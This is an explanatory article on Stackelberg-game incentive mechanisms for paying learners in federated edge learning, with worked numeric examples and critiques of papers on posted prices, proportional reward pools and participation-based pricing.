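# Stackelberg games for paying learners to take part in federated edge learning

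## What is federated edge learning, and why would learners need to be paid?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. For example, a phone keeps the text somebody types on it and sends over the network only the changes that training on this text makes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method under that name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Federated edge learning does this near the edge of the network, on phones, sensors, cars or small local data centres.

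A learner is a device together with its owner, who decides whether to take part and how much. The server is the party, usually a company, that wants the model and runs the computer that combines the learners' work. The learner uses its own resources to train a model that mostly benefits someone else, so the server may have to offer something in return. A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, represents such an offer. One side commits to a price, and the other side responds.

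### One round of training

The server starts with a model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. In each round, it picks some of the available learners and sends them the current weights. Each learner trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's error on them, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch, perhaps going through all its data several times. The learners then send their new weights back, and the server averages them.

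Learners with more data count for more in the average. If learner k holds n_k of the n examples used in the round and returns the weights w_k, the new model is

w = (n_1/n)·w_1 + (n_2/n)·w_2 + …

Say one learner has 100 examples and returns 0.2 for a certain weight, while another has 300 examples and returns 0.6. The new value is 0.5. The server then sends out the averaged model and the next round begins.

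*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how this runs at Google. Tens of thousands of phones may report that they are ready, and the server picks a few hundred. On average, 6 to 10% of these drop out because of computing errors, lost connections or owners unplugging them. The server therefore invites 30% more phones than it needs, and abandons the round if too few report back in time. One model that predicts the next word on Google's Gboard keyboard was trained in 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, with data from 1.5 million users. Apple and Meta have also built production systems, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

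### What the edge adds

A distant cloud server can become a bottleneck when thousands of devices keep sending it models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for moving the work to edge servers, which are close to where the data is produced, in *Incentive mechanism design for semi-asynchronous blockchain-based federated edge learning*. In their system, the edge servers are the learners. In other systems, the learners are often phones, and a base station or a nearby edge server collects their updates.

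Either way, the server has to work with wireless links, batteries and very uneven hardware. In *FedScale* (2021), a benchmark built from measurements of real phones, computing and network speeds differ by a factor of ten or more, even after excluding phones with 2 GB of memory or less and phones without Wi-Fi. Availability also varies with the time of day. Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, because people charge their phones at night. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) points out that availability also depends on battery level, usage and network conditions, often in ways the server has no information about.

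### What a learner gives up, and what it gets

The most obvious thing learners give up is energy, though small models use very little of it. *Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (Gao, Tavallaie and Zomaya, 2026) measured the charge used by one local training run of image classifiers on three Google Pixel phones. It ranged from 0.3 mAh for a network that recognizes handwritten digits to 8 mAh for a larger network, on batteries that hold several thousand mAh. On the heaviest task, the newer Pixel 8a used about three times as much charge as the Pixel 5.

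*Moss* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen training methods on a high-end Huawei phone, a Pixel 5 and a smart TV with 1 GB of memory. It estimated the energy used by a complete training job by measuring five rounds and scaling up. The paper's own method needed about five hours for the large model, and its average energy use was 10.8% of the Huawei's battery. The method that used the most energy needed 1.2 full charges, and another method's total traffic reached 1.2 GB.

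Even 1.2 battery charges, though, cost less than one cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity bill can hardly be why learners would need to be paid. More plausible reasons are a battery that is empty by noon, a gigabyte used from a metered data plan, or a phone that is slow when its owner wants to use it. An incentive model whose cost term includes only energy may leave these out.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the energy needed for a given amount of training rises with the square of the processor's clock frequency, so doing the same work in half the time takes four times the energy. Because energy use rises faster than speed, a learner has a reason to choose a moderate level of effort instead of giving everything or nothing.

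Taking part can also reduce a learner's privacy. The raw data stays on the device, but the update can reveal some of it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs are word counts. If an update is computed from all of the local data, its non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Updates to larger networks are harder to interpret, but *Specialized federated learning using a mixture of experts* (2020) cites work that reconstructed properties of the training data from them in some settings. In at least one Stackelberg model, from *Trading Data For Learning* (2020), the server pays for the privacy loss, though the paper leaves the cost of computing and communication to future work.

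In return, a learner may get money, reputation or a share in the finished model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) counts all of these as payment. A better model is a weak incentive by itself. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) notes that the model comes late, that nobody knows in advance how good it will be, and that everybody shares it. One phone among a million barely changes the keyboard's predictions, so its owner would get nearly the same keyboard without contributing.

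Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya write that participation drops significantly without incentives, but Google's system is a large counterexample. Bonawitz and colleagues reported about ten million active devices a day and described no payments. They kept the burden on users close to zero by having each phone train only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and stop as soon as any of these conditions fails. According to *FLeet* (2020), users notice nothing under this rule, but few devices are available at any moment, and an application that needs fresh data during the day cannot wait until night. The case for paying learners is strongest where this rule is unsuitable, or where the party that wants the model has no popular app of its own through which to reach people.

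### Why it matters who takes part

Training is slow when too few learners take part. McMahan and colleagues spread the data over 100 simulated learners and counted the rounds a small network needed to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy.

| Learners per round | Data evenly mixed | Most learners hold only two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 rounds | 3,275 rounds |
| 10 | 87 rounds | 664 rounds |
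| 100 | 70 rounds | 380 rounds |

Going from one learner to ten helps a great deal, but going from ten to a hundred helps much less. Google likewise found that a few hundred phones per round were enough for most models. The gap between the two columns is harder to close by recruiting more learners. Real data is more like the data in the right-hand column, because people type and photograph different things.

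Leaving out whole groups of people does more lasting damage to a model than having few learners. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, which almost excludes them from training, though Google had not seen worse models as a result. Learners with poor wireless links are also under-represented, a concern that *Hidden in Rounds* (2026) traces through the literature on choosing learners. People who opt out may also differ from those who stay, for instance because their data is sensitive or because the model already works badly for them. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) simulated such opt-outs on a simple classification task. Accuracy fell, and adding more willing learners did not restore it.

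Reweighting did bring it back. If a certain kind of learner has a one-in-four chance of being in a round, the server counts each of its updates four times. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) splits that chance into the probability that a learner ever enrols and the probability that an enrolled learner takes part in a given round. Correcting for only the second can leave an error that no amount of further training removes. Reweighting also requires everyone's chance to be above zero, because no weight can make up for a group that never appears. Payment could bring in people who would otherwise stay away, which reweighting cannot do. But a price that attracts only those willing to train for the least money could just as well make the group larger without making it more representative.

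### A buyer and a seller

One small example is enough to show the game theory behind such prices. A server wants to buy nights of training from a single learner, and each night is worth 7 to the server. The first night costs the learner 1 and the second costs 3, because the phone's owner is less willing to give up the phone for a second night. The server can pay 2 or 4 per night, and the learner can work zero, one or two nights.

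The server's payoff is the value of the work minus the payment, and the learner's payoff is the payment minus the cost. Each cell lists the server's payoff first.

| Price per night | No nights | One night | Two nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 | 10, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. At a price of 2, the learner's best response is one night, and at a price of 4 it is two nights.

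Suppose first that both choose at the same time. The server does best to pay 2 however much the learner works, and the learner, expecting this, works one night. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. The payoffs are 5 and 1.

Now suppose the server moves first, as the leader, by announcing a price that it has to honour, and the learner follows. We can find the outcome by backward induction, which means working out what the learner would do at every possible price and then finding the server's best price given those responses. At a price of 2, the learner works one night and the server's payoff is 5. At a price of 4, the learner works two nights and the server's payoff is 6. The server therefore announces 4 and the learner works both nights. This pair of choices is the Stackelberg equilibrium, and it leaves both sides better off than before,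 with payoffs of 6 for the server and 4 for the learner.

Announcing a price first helps the server only if something holds it to that price, such as an enforceable contract or a reputation it needs to protect. Otherwise, once the learner has worked two nights, the server would rather pay 2 per night and keep 10. A learner who expects this does not believe an announced price of 4 and works only one night, so the two are back at 5 and 1. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe using a smart contract to bind the server. This is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically once an update has passed its checks.

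In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses a price knowing that the follower's response will change with it. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the equilibrium by a test in which the leader tries other prices while the follower's action stays fixed. That is the test for a Nash equilibrium, and the outcome above fails it because, with two nights of work fixed, the server prefers to pay 2. Tu and colleagues also write that the leader earns more than the follower, which is true in the example but not in general. If the learner also got a benefit of 3 from the better model whenever it did any work, nobody's choice would change, but the learner would have 7 and the server 6. The leader is guaranteed to do at least as well as it would at a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided the follower has a single best response to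 each price.

With many learners, each one's payoff may depend on what the others do once the server has announced its price, for example because they share a fixed reward or because friends like to take part together. The learners then play a game among themselves, and the server has to predict the Nash equilibrium of that game. If there are several equilibria, the server cannot be sure which one its price will produce.

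### What the server may not know

The server in the example knew the learner's costs exactly. This is a case of complete information, in which every player knows the costs, values and social ties that enter the payoffs. Under incomplete information, some of these are private, and the other players know at most how likely each possibility is. Three gaps in the server's knowledge are common in federated learning, and they need different remedies.

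The most familiar private characteristic, or "type" as economists call it, is the learner's cost. Suppose half of all learners have an old battery, so the first night costs them 3 and the second costs 5. They refuse to work at a price of 2 and work one night at a price of 4. A server that cannot tell old batteries from new has to go by averages, which are 2.5 per learner at a price of 2 and 4.5 at a price of 4.

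A learner whose friends also take part may benefit more from joining and accept a lower payment. But the server may not know the social ties between learners, and learners may know only their own. Each learner then has to guess how many others will join. The natural prediction is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every learner does the best it can on average, given its own type and its beliefs about the others.

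Finally, the server may not know whether a learner did the work. This problem, called hidden action, would remain even if the server knew every learner's costs and friendships. A device can return an update without having trained honestly. A missing update is weak evidence of cheating, since up to a tenth of Google's phones dropped out without anyone meaning to cheat. Privacy protections make checking harder. Google's phones take part anonymously, and an optional encryption scheme, secure aggregation, lets the server see only the sum of many updates. A server that pays per unit of work has to count each learner's units and know where to send the money, so the system may have to weaken these protections or count the work in a way that preserves them.

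The server can post a price for learners' work, but auctions and contracts are common alternatives. In an auction, typically a reverse one, learners state the price they want and the server picks among the offers. In a contract scheme, the server offers several options, each pairing an amount of work with a payment, designed so that each type of learner prefers the option meant for it.

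## How does a price set in advance draw learners in?

In the two-night example, the server had one learner and a choice of two prices. *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (Sarikaya and Ercetin, 2019) solves a game with any price and any number of learners, under complete information.

In this game, the server pays learners to train faster. Each learner trains on only one small batch per round, and the server waits for all of them to finish. A learner finishes sooner if it devotes more of its processor to the job, so the participation level is computing power, P, measured in processor cycles per second.

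### The learner's choice

The server offers a price q per unit of power, so the learner earns qP. Its energy cost is κcP², where c is the number of processor cycles the job takes and κ depends on the chip. The learner's payoff is

qP − κcP²

An extra unit of power always brings in q, but its cost is about 2κcP, which rises with the power already in use. The learner adds power until the two are equal:

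P = q/(2κc)

If the device reaches its maximum power first, it stops there.

Suppose κc is 0.5 and the price is 5. The learner chooses P = 5, receives 25 and spends 12.5 on energy, so it keeps 12.5. It makes a profit because the server pays the same price for every unit of power, but each unit costs the learner more than the one before. The first unit costs 0.5, and the next four cost 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. To get the whole of the fifth unit, the server has to offer a price of 5, which it then also pays for the four cheaper units. With this cost function, the learner always keeps exactly half of its pay, even though the server knows its costs.

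The server would pay less with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It could offer slightly more than 12.5 for five units and nothing for any other amount, and the learner would still accept. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), a survey, describes a contract scheme that, for this reason, earned the server more than a Stackelberg price. If every unit cost the learner the same, though, a per-unit price could also leave the learner with almost no profit, because the server could buy every available unit at a price just above that cost.

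### The server's choice

The server's cost is V times the expected length of a round, plus its payments to learners, where V is the value of one unit of time to the server. The payments in a round cannot exceed a budget B.

The model treats computing times as random because a phone may be busy with other things. They follow an exponential distribution, so a learner's chance of finishing in the next moment does not depend on how long it has been running. A learner with power P completes jobs at an average rate of P/c per unit of time, so one job takes c/P on average. Sarikaya and Ercetin call P/c the mean completion time, which would make stronger devices slower, but their formula for the wait and proofs treat it as the rate.

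That formula follows a derivation in Bibinger's *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables* (2013) and also covers learners of different speeds. For two learners with rates λ₁ and λ₂, the expected wait until both finish is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ − 1/(λ₁ + λ₂). If K learners all have the same rate λ, the first finishes after 1/(Kλ) on average, the next takes another 1/((K−1)λ), and so on until the last, which takes another 1/λ. These times add up to an expected wait of H_K/λ, where H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For four learners H_K is 2.08, so the slowest takes about twice as long as an average one.

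If V is large enough, the server spends its whole budget. Each of K identical learners then receives B/K. At a price of q, a learner earns qP = q²/(2κc), and setting this equal to B/K gives the price:

q = √(2Bκc/K)

With B = 100, K = 4 and κc = 0.5, the price is 5, as in the example above. Each learner receives 25 and keeps 12.5 after costs, so half of the server's budget becomes their surplus.

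Sarikaya and Ercetin prove only that equal prices satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum. Equal prices are optimal, though, because slowing one learner down adds more to the wait than speeding another up by the same amount takes away.

In the example with c = 1, the server should spend its full budget of 100 only if V, the value it places on a unit of time, is at least 480. A round then takes 0.42 units of time on average. If V is 60, the server does better to spend 25. Its price is then 2.5 and a round takes 0.83, so its total cost is 75, compared with 125 if it spent the full budget.

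When learners differ, the server may do better with individual prices than with a uniform one. Sarikaya and Ercetin give no closed formula for this case, but their equations show how expensive slow devices are. At a uniform price, a device that needs three times as many cycles for the same job devotes a third as much power to it, so it takes nine times as long. To bring it up to the others' speed, the server would have to pay it 27 times as much as each of them. Giving such a device less work may be better. In *FedPLT* (2026), slower devices train a smaller part of the model so that all devices finish at about the same time.

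### How many learners to pay

Putting the price and the wait together, the expected length of a round is

c · H_K · √(2κcK/B)

It grows with √K times H_K. The √K is there because the learners share one budget, so each of them earns less and works more slowly. The H_K is there because the slowest member of a larger group takes longer. These are the values for a budget of 100, with κ = 0.5 and c = 1:

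| Learners | Price | Average time per learner | Expected length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 5.19 |

But more learners also mean fewer rounds. *Tail-Latency-Aware Federated Learning with Pinching Antenna* (2026) shows that when the server draws new participants each round, the expected training time is the expected number of rounds multiplied by the expected length of a round. The best number of learners depends on whether the number of rounds or their length changes faster as learners are added.

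Sarikaya and Ercetin simulated this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a one-layer classifier with a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) and drew the computing times at random. The cycles per job ranged from 500 to 1,500 across learners. They measured the time the model took to reach a target error, averaged over 50 runs. At every budget, the training time first fell as they added learners and then rose. The best number of learners was higher for stricter targets and for larger budgets. The simulated learners follow the formula for P by construction, and no device owner was offered a price, so the results concern the waiting and not whether payment works.

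Training time falls at first even though going from one learner to two makes each round about 2.1 times as long, so the number of rounds must drop by more than half. Sarikaya and Ercetin attribute this drop to the greater diversity of the data. Dutta, Joshi and colleagues (2018) offer a more specific reason in *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race*. In their analysis, with a fixed learning rate, the error levels off at a floor inversely proportional to the number of learners. If the floor is 0.10 for one learner, reaching a target of 0.03 takes at least four learners. This would also explain why stricter targets call for more learners.

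The effect of the budget is harder to explain. In the formula above, doubling the budget shortens a round by 29% whatever the number of learners, so the best number should stay the same, even when learners differ. The cap on each device's power may explain the effect, because once a few learners are running at their maximum, extra money helps only if it goes to new ones.

The budget also covers only one round, so a server that needs more rounds pays more in total. The next table combines the model's round times with the round counts that McMahan and colleagues reported for learners who mostly hold examples of only two digits. Those round counts come from a different network and training method, so the numbers are only an illustration.

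| Learners | Rounds | Time at 100 per round | Total paid | Time if the total is 66,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,275 | 328 | 327,500 | 727 |
| 10 | 664 | 615 | 66,400 | 615 |
| 100 | 380 | 1,971 | 38,000 | 1,491 |

With a budget of 100 per round, a single learner is fastest but costs the server almost five times as much as ten learners. With a total budget of 66,400 spread evenly over the rounds, ten learners are fastest. Advice that holds only the budget per round constant may therefore mislead a server with a fixed total to spend.

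The model also leaves out the time it takes to send updates. *Communication-Efficient Device Scheduling for Federated Learning Using Lyapunov Optimization* (2025) compares one, five and ten devices per round. Using one device was fastest when computing took little time relative to communication, but larger groups were faster when computing took longer. *Beyond Assumptions* (2025) found in measurements over real 5G networks that adding devices increased communication time, because they share the network, but reduced computing time, because each device held a smaller part of the data.

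Finally, much of the problem disappears if the server does not wait for everybody. With 100 learners in the first table above, waiting for only the first 90 cuts a round from 5.19 to 2.26. Dutta and colleagues point out that ignoring the slowest learners does little harm when the data is well mixed, but that this may change when learners hold different kinds of data. The server can also use each update as it arrives, in which case spreading the budget over more learners makes updates arrive faster. For the same money, a hundred learners together supply ten times as much power as one, because each works at a level where its costs are still low. However, many updates then start from an outdated model, and in the comparison by Dutta and colleagues the error fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value.

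### A fixed pool instead of a price

A server that posts a per-unit price must predict its total bill. To avoid this, it can announce a fixed sum and divide it among the learners in proportion to their contributions. *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2012) analysed this scheme for phones that collect sensor data. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) applies it to learners that buy training data from workers. In the latter, the participation level x is an amount of data, and each unit costs the learner the same.

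Let the pool be τ, the number of learners M, and the total contribution X. A learner that contributes x at a unit cost of u has the payoff

(x/X)·τ − u·x

One more unit increases its share of the pool, but also increases the total by which the server divides. The gain in pay per extra unit is τ(X − x)/X², and the learner contributes until this equals u. Rearranging gives

x = X − u·X²/τ

Adding this up over all learners gives X = M·X − (X²/τ)·Σu, where Σu is the sum of their unit costs. Solving for X gives

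X = (M − 1)·τ/Σu

With a pool of 100 and four learners whose unit cost is 5, the total contribution is 300/20 = 15. Each learner contributes 3.75, receives 25, spends 18.75 and keeps 6.25.

This surplus arises because learners limit their contributions, not because costs rise. In the example, learners earn 6.67 per unit and every unit costs them 5, yet nobody contributes more, because an extra unit would lower the pay for all the units the learner already provides. As the group grows, each learner has less influence on the rate of pay and so holds back less. Identical learners keep τ/M² each, so ten of them keep 1 each and spend the other 90% of the pool on costs, although the total contribution is only 18. In the simulations of Yang and colleagues, a user's payoff also fell as more people became interested.

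Learners with high costs stay out. If the fourth learner's unit cost is 8 instead of 5, the other three contribute 13.3 in total and earn 7.5 per unit, which is less than the fourth learner's cost. The formula is valid only for learners who take part, and it gives the fourth a negative contribution if applied to all four. Cao and colleagues remove such learners and recalculate. In one of their runs, this removed one of four learners after the first round.

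The server then chooses the size of the pool. Cao and colleagues assume the model is worth a·ln(1 + bX) to it, where a and b are constants, so each additional unit of data is worth less than the one before. The best pool is a − Σu/(b(M − 1)). If this is negative, the learners are too expensive for the server, so it should offer nothing.

### When an offer has only one outcome

With a per-unit price and rising marginal costs, each learner has exactly one best response to each offer. Its payoff, qP − κcP², is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, and it does not depend on what the other learners do. In the Nash equilibrium among the learners, each therefore chooses the amount that maximizes its own payoff. If marginal cost were constant, learners would contribute nothing below a certain price and as much as they could above it, and at exactly that price they would be indifferent between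 all amounts.

The server also needs a best choice of reward rate. In *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of payoff for learners who choose how many times to go through their data. They write that the server's payoff is concave too, but by their formula this is true only once the training round number exceeds ω/(2c), where ω measures how close a learner's model is to the shared one and c is now the learner's cost coefficient. When costs are very low, the payoff is not concave in the early rounds, and the server would raise its reward rate to the upper limit.

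In a pool, each learner's best contribution depends on what the others contribute. If somebody else contributes, a learner's payoff again has a single peak, and Cao and colleagues conclude from this that an equilibrium exists. Yang and colleagues showed that there is only one. At least two learners must take part in equilibrium, because if nobody contributed, any one learner could win the whole pool with a tiny effort, and a single contributor could halve its effort and still receive everything. For any given group of participants, the formula fixes what each of them contributes, and comparing costs with pay leaves only one possible group.

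A more general condition is strong monotonicity. Roughly, it requires that a learner's incentive to increase its contribution respond more strongly to the size of that contribution than to the other learners' contributions. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) uses this condition to guarantee a unique equilibrium in a game where learners choose how much data to train on.

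Even when the equilibrium is unique, learners have to find it. In a pool, they need to know the total, which they normally cannot see. In *FEDBUD*, Liu and Wang (2026) give every learner an estimate of the total, work out how learners would respond, and correct the estimate until it matches the responses. They prove that a matching estimate exists. Learners don't need this step with a per-unit price, because the price is all they need to know about the rest of the system.

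Fixed costs can create several equilibria where there was one. Cao and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from each learner's payoff for computing and communication, and set it to 4 in their experiments. This amount doesn't affect their derivation, because it doesn't depend on how much a learner contributes, but it matters if a learner can avoid it by not taking part. In the example with four identical learners, all four taking part is an equilibrium, because each would still keep 2.25, down from 6.25. It is also an equilibrium for only three to take part, because the fourth could earn at most 3.37 by joining, less than the fixed cost of 4. The same pool of 100 can therefore buy either 15 or 13.3 units of data, depending on whom the learners expect to take part.

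## What should the server pay for?

In the games so far, learners sell computing power or data by the unit. The server's goal, however, is an accurate model, and what it pays for affects who takes part and what the model learns.

Suppose four phones hold 100 photos each, and the model has a single weight. Training on any of the three city phones gives a weight of 0.2, and training on the fourth phone, in a village, gives 1.0. The average of all four is 0.4. Each photo costs a city owner 1 and the village owner 3, because the village has a poor connection. If the server offers 2 per photo, only the city phones take part and the weight settles at 0.2. More rounds or more photos from the same phones wouldn't change this. A server that only counts photos would pay for the village phone's photos last, if at all.

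Most earlier mechanisms pay a fixed group of learners, chosen for their amount of data or their hardware, and train on that group from start to finish. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) object in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* that if the group's data is unrepresentative, training converges to the wrong model.

### Thorough training

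In *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning* (Pandey, Tran and colleagues, 2019), the server pays each learner for how thoroughly it trains. A learner's participation level is its local accuracy, 1 − θ, where θ is the share of the possible improvement on its own data that it fails to make in a round. θ ranges from 0, when the learner has found the best solution for its data, to 1, when it has made no improvement.

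Sloppy local training means more rounds. Their number is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), with θ taken from the least accurate learner in the group. Thorough training means more local steps, in proportion to log(1/θ). The server offers everybody the same rate r and pays r(1 − θ), while the learner's cost is

(1 + θ) · (νT + (1 − ν)γ·log(1/θ))

Here T is the time it takes to send an update, γ measures how hard the local problem is, and ν is the weight of communication relative to computing. The factor 1 + θ approximates the number of rounds and is accurate only for small θ. At θ = 0.5 it gives 1.5, but the correct value is 2.

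The learner trains until more accuracy would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

1/θ − log(1/θ) = (r + νT)/((1 − ν)γ) − 1

With ν = 0.5 and T = γ = 1, the right-hand side is 2r. The last column below compares the number of rounds with the number under perfect local training.

| Left undone (θ) | Rate (r) | Learner's pay | Learner's cost | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
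| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 1.11 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the number of rounds by more than a third. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts it by only another 11%, and the rate more than doubles.

In the first two rows, the learner loses money. The equation gives the best accuracy for a learner that is already taking part, even if that learner would be better off staying out. Pandey and colleagues treat θ = 1 as staying out, yet their formula still subtracts the learner's communication cost at that point. In this example, the learner would not join until the rate reached about 1.95.

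Because the least accurate learner determines the number of rounds, the server admits only learners whose θ is below a threshold. It ranks learners by the lowest rate at which each would meet the threshold, so it needs to compare only the cheapest learner, the cheapest two, and so on, instead of every possible group. To choose the threshold in advance, Pandey and colleagues assume that the learners' values of θ are spread evenly over some range. They maximize the value of the model plus a term that grows with the number of learners admitted. This second term has more weight when more learners apply, so the threshold rises.

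Pandey and colleagues report a gain of up to 22% "in the offered reward" from a simulation with four learners, which appears to mean that the server pays a lower rate. In a second comparison, they report a gain of up to 71%, with rates at the strictest threshold of 5.22 for their method and 18 for the baseline. That baseline sets its rate by the worst response among the learners, and they themselves call it inefficient. The results concern rates and payoffs, so they don't show whether the trained model is any better.

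The village phone could pass this admission test, since θ compares a learner only with the best result on its own data. But a learner with mislabelled photos could pass for the same reason. The server would also struggle to check θ, because the comparison requires the learner's data.

### Data, with the learners setting the price

Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*, reverse the roles. The learners lead by announcing a price per unit of their training data, and the server follows by deciding how much to buy from each. In their model, s units from one learner are worth a − b·exp(−cs) to the server, so each unit adds less than the one before. The server buys until the next unit is worth only its price q:

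s = (1/c)·ln(cb/q)

At prices above cb it buys nothing.

Suppose a = b = 10, c = 1, and each unit costs the learner 1. If the server leads, it can offer barely more than 1 per unit and buy 2.3 units, keeping 6.7 and leaving the learner almost nothing. If the learner leads, it sets the price at 4.58, which maximizes its profit. The server then buys only 0.78 units and keeps 1.8, while the learner earns 2.8. Letting the learner lead therefore gives it a profit, but the model is trained on a third as much data and the two sides together earn 4.6 instead of 6.7.

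The learner can charge this much because the server values each learner's data separately, so learners can't undercut each other. If the three city phones held interchangeable photos, competition would push their prices down towards cost. The village phone has no such competitor, so its owner could charge a high price, provided the server recognizes what the photos are worth.

Learners in this model also sell each other a relay service. A learner far from the server can send its update to a nearby learner, which averages it with its own update and passes on the result for a fixed fee. The update has to arrive before the relay finishes training. A learner that sells a lot of data trains for longer, which gives other learners more time to use it as a relay but makes it harder for its own update to reach a relay in time.

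Feng and colleagues simulated nine devices. Device 4 charged the least, sold the most data and became the relay for devices 5 and 6. Device 7, which relayed for device 3, charged the most, which they attribute to the extra information in its combined update. But in their formula, the server's demand depends only on a device's own data. Device 7 also has the highest cb of the nine in their parameters, which would be enough to explain its price.

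### How often a learner takes part

In Luo and colleagues' model, the server pays learners for how often they take part. Each learner has a participation level q, the probability that it takes part in any given round. The server offers each learner an individual price P, so the learner earns Pq. Its cost is cq², which covers computing, communication and whatever else the owner could have earned in that time.

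Because q is squared, taking part twice as often costs four times as much. This is debatable, since each round uses about the same amount of battery. But the derivation needs a cost that rises faster than q, because with a constant cost per round learners would again choose to take part in every round or none.

The server divides each learner's update by q to keep the average unbiased. Suppose the village phone takes part in a quarter of the rounds and the city phones take part in all of them. Starting from a weight of 0, the city phones alone give 0.15 in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth the village phone adds 1.0, which makes 1.15. The average is 0.4, the same as with everyone present, but the result now varies widely from round to round.

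Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that remains after training. The part that depends on who takes part is the sum, over all learners, of

K·(1 − q)/q

K is larger for learners that hold more data or whose data can change the weights more in a single step. The sum is zero if every learner always takes part, and it grows without limit as any learner's q approaches zero. The server sets prices to make this sum as small as its budget allows. The proof requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which rules out most neural networks.

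### Why a costlier learner may get a higher price

A learner that cares only about money chooses q = P/(2c), so the server pays it 2cq² in total. To minimize the error bound under a fixed budget, the server sets prices so that q is proportional to the cube root of K/c, which makes the price proportional to the cube root of Kc². A learner with the same K but eight times the cost therefore takes part half as often, at four times the price.

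The table compares this with a uniform price for two learners with the same K, costs of c = 1 and c = 8, and a total budget of 1.5.

| | Uniform price | Individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the cheaper learner | 1.63 | 1 |
| Price for the costlier learner | 1.63 | 4 |
| Cheaper learner takes part in | 82% of rounds | 50% of rounds |
| Costlier learner takes part in | 10% of rounds | 25% of rounds |
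| Sum of (1 − q)/q | 9.0 | 4.0 |

At the uniform price, the costlier learner takes part in one round out of ten and its update is weighted tenfold, which makes the model very noisy. Raising its participation rate from 10% to 25% removes more noise than lowering the cheaper learner's from 82% to 50% adds. The server therefore shifts money to the costlier learner, even though it does less work per unit of money, which a server that counts only the amount of work would never do.

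Learners with a larger K also get higher prices. This helps the village phone if its photos pull the model strongly in a new direction, but mislabelled photos may pull just as strongly. Luo and colleagues suggest that learners report the size of these pulls themselves, but learners would then have a reason to exaggerate, because a larger reported pull brings a higher price.

### Learners who pay the server

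Some learners want the model for their own use. Luo and colleagues give each learner a value v per unit of improvement over the model it could train alone. The price that leads a learner to choose q is then

P = 2cq − vK/q²

The second term is how much the learner gains from the better model when it participates a little more. The server can subtract this gain from the price, and if v is high enough, the price becomes negative, so the learner pays to take part.

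Whatever its costs and data, a learner pays the server if it values a small reduction in error at more than a third of what the same reduction would cost the server. Keen learners also take part less often than others with the same costs and data, because the server charges them so much that they hold back. It spends the money on learners who need to be paid. With synthetic data and 40 learners, three paid the server when v averaged 4,000, and five when it averaged 80,000.

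These payments depend on what happens when a learner stays away. In the formula, the error bound goes to infinity as q goes to zero, so a learner who cares about the model at all would suffer an unlimited loss by leaving. Real learners could instead keep the models they trained alone, or wait for the others to finish and use theirs. The server would drop the missing learner from the average and accept some bias. If the game included these options, learners would probably pay much less, and some might pay nothing.

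### The hardware test

Luo and colleagues tested the prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, with a laptop as the server. They spread the data unevenly; on MNIST, each device held between one and six of the ten digits. They drew costs and values at random and averaged 20 runs. The table shows how many seconds each method took to train a simple classifier to a target accuracy with the same budget.

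| Data | Individual prices | Prices proportional to data | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 | 759 | 871 |
| MNIST | 411 | 1,096 | 1,767 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 1,412 | 1,766 | 2,645 |

The paper reports a 69% time saving on MNIST compared with uniform pricing, but the times in its table give 77%. The savings on the other two data sets were 23% and 47%. On all three, paying in proportion to the amount of data did better than a uniform price, but worse than prices that also took into account costs and the data's influence on training.

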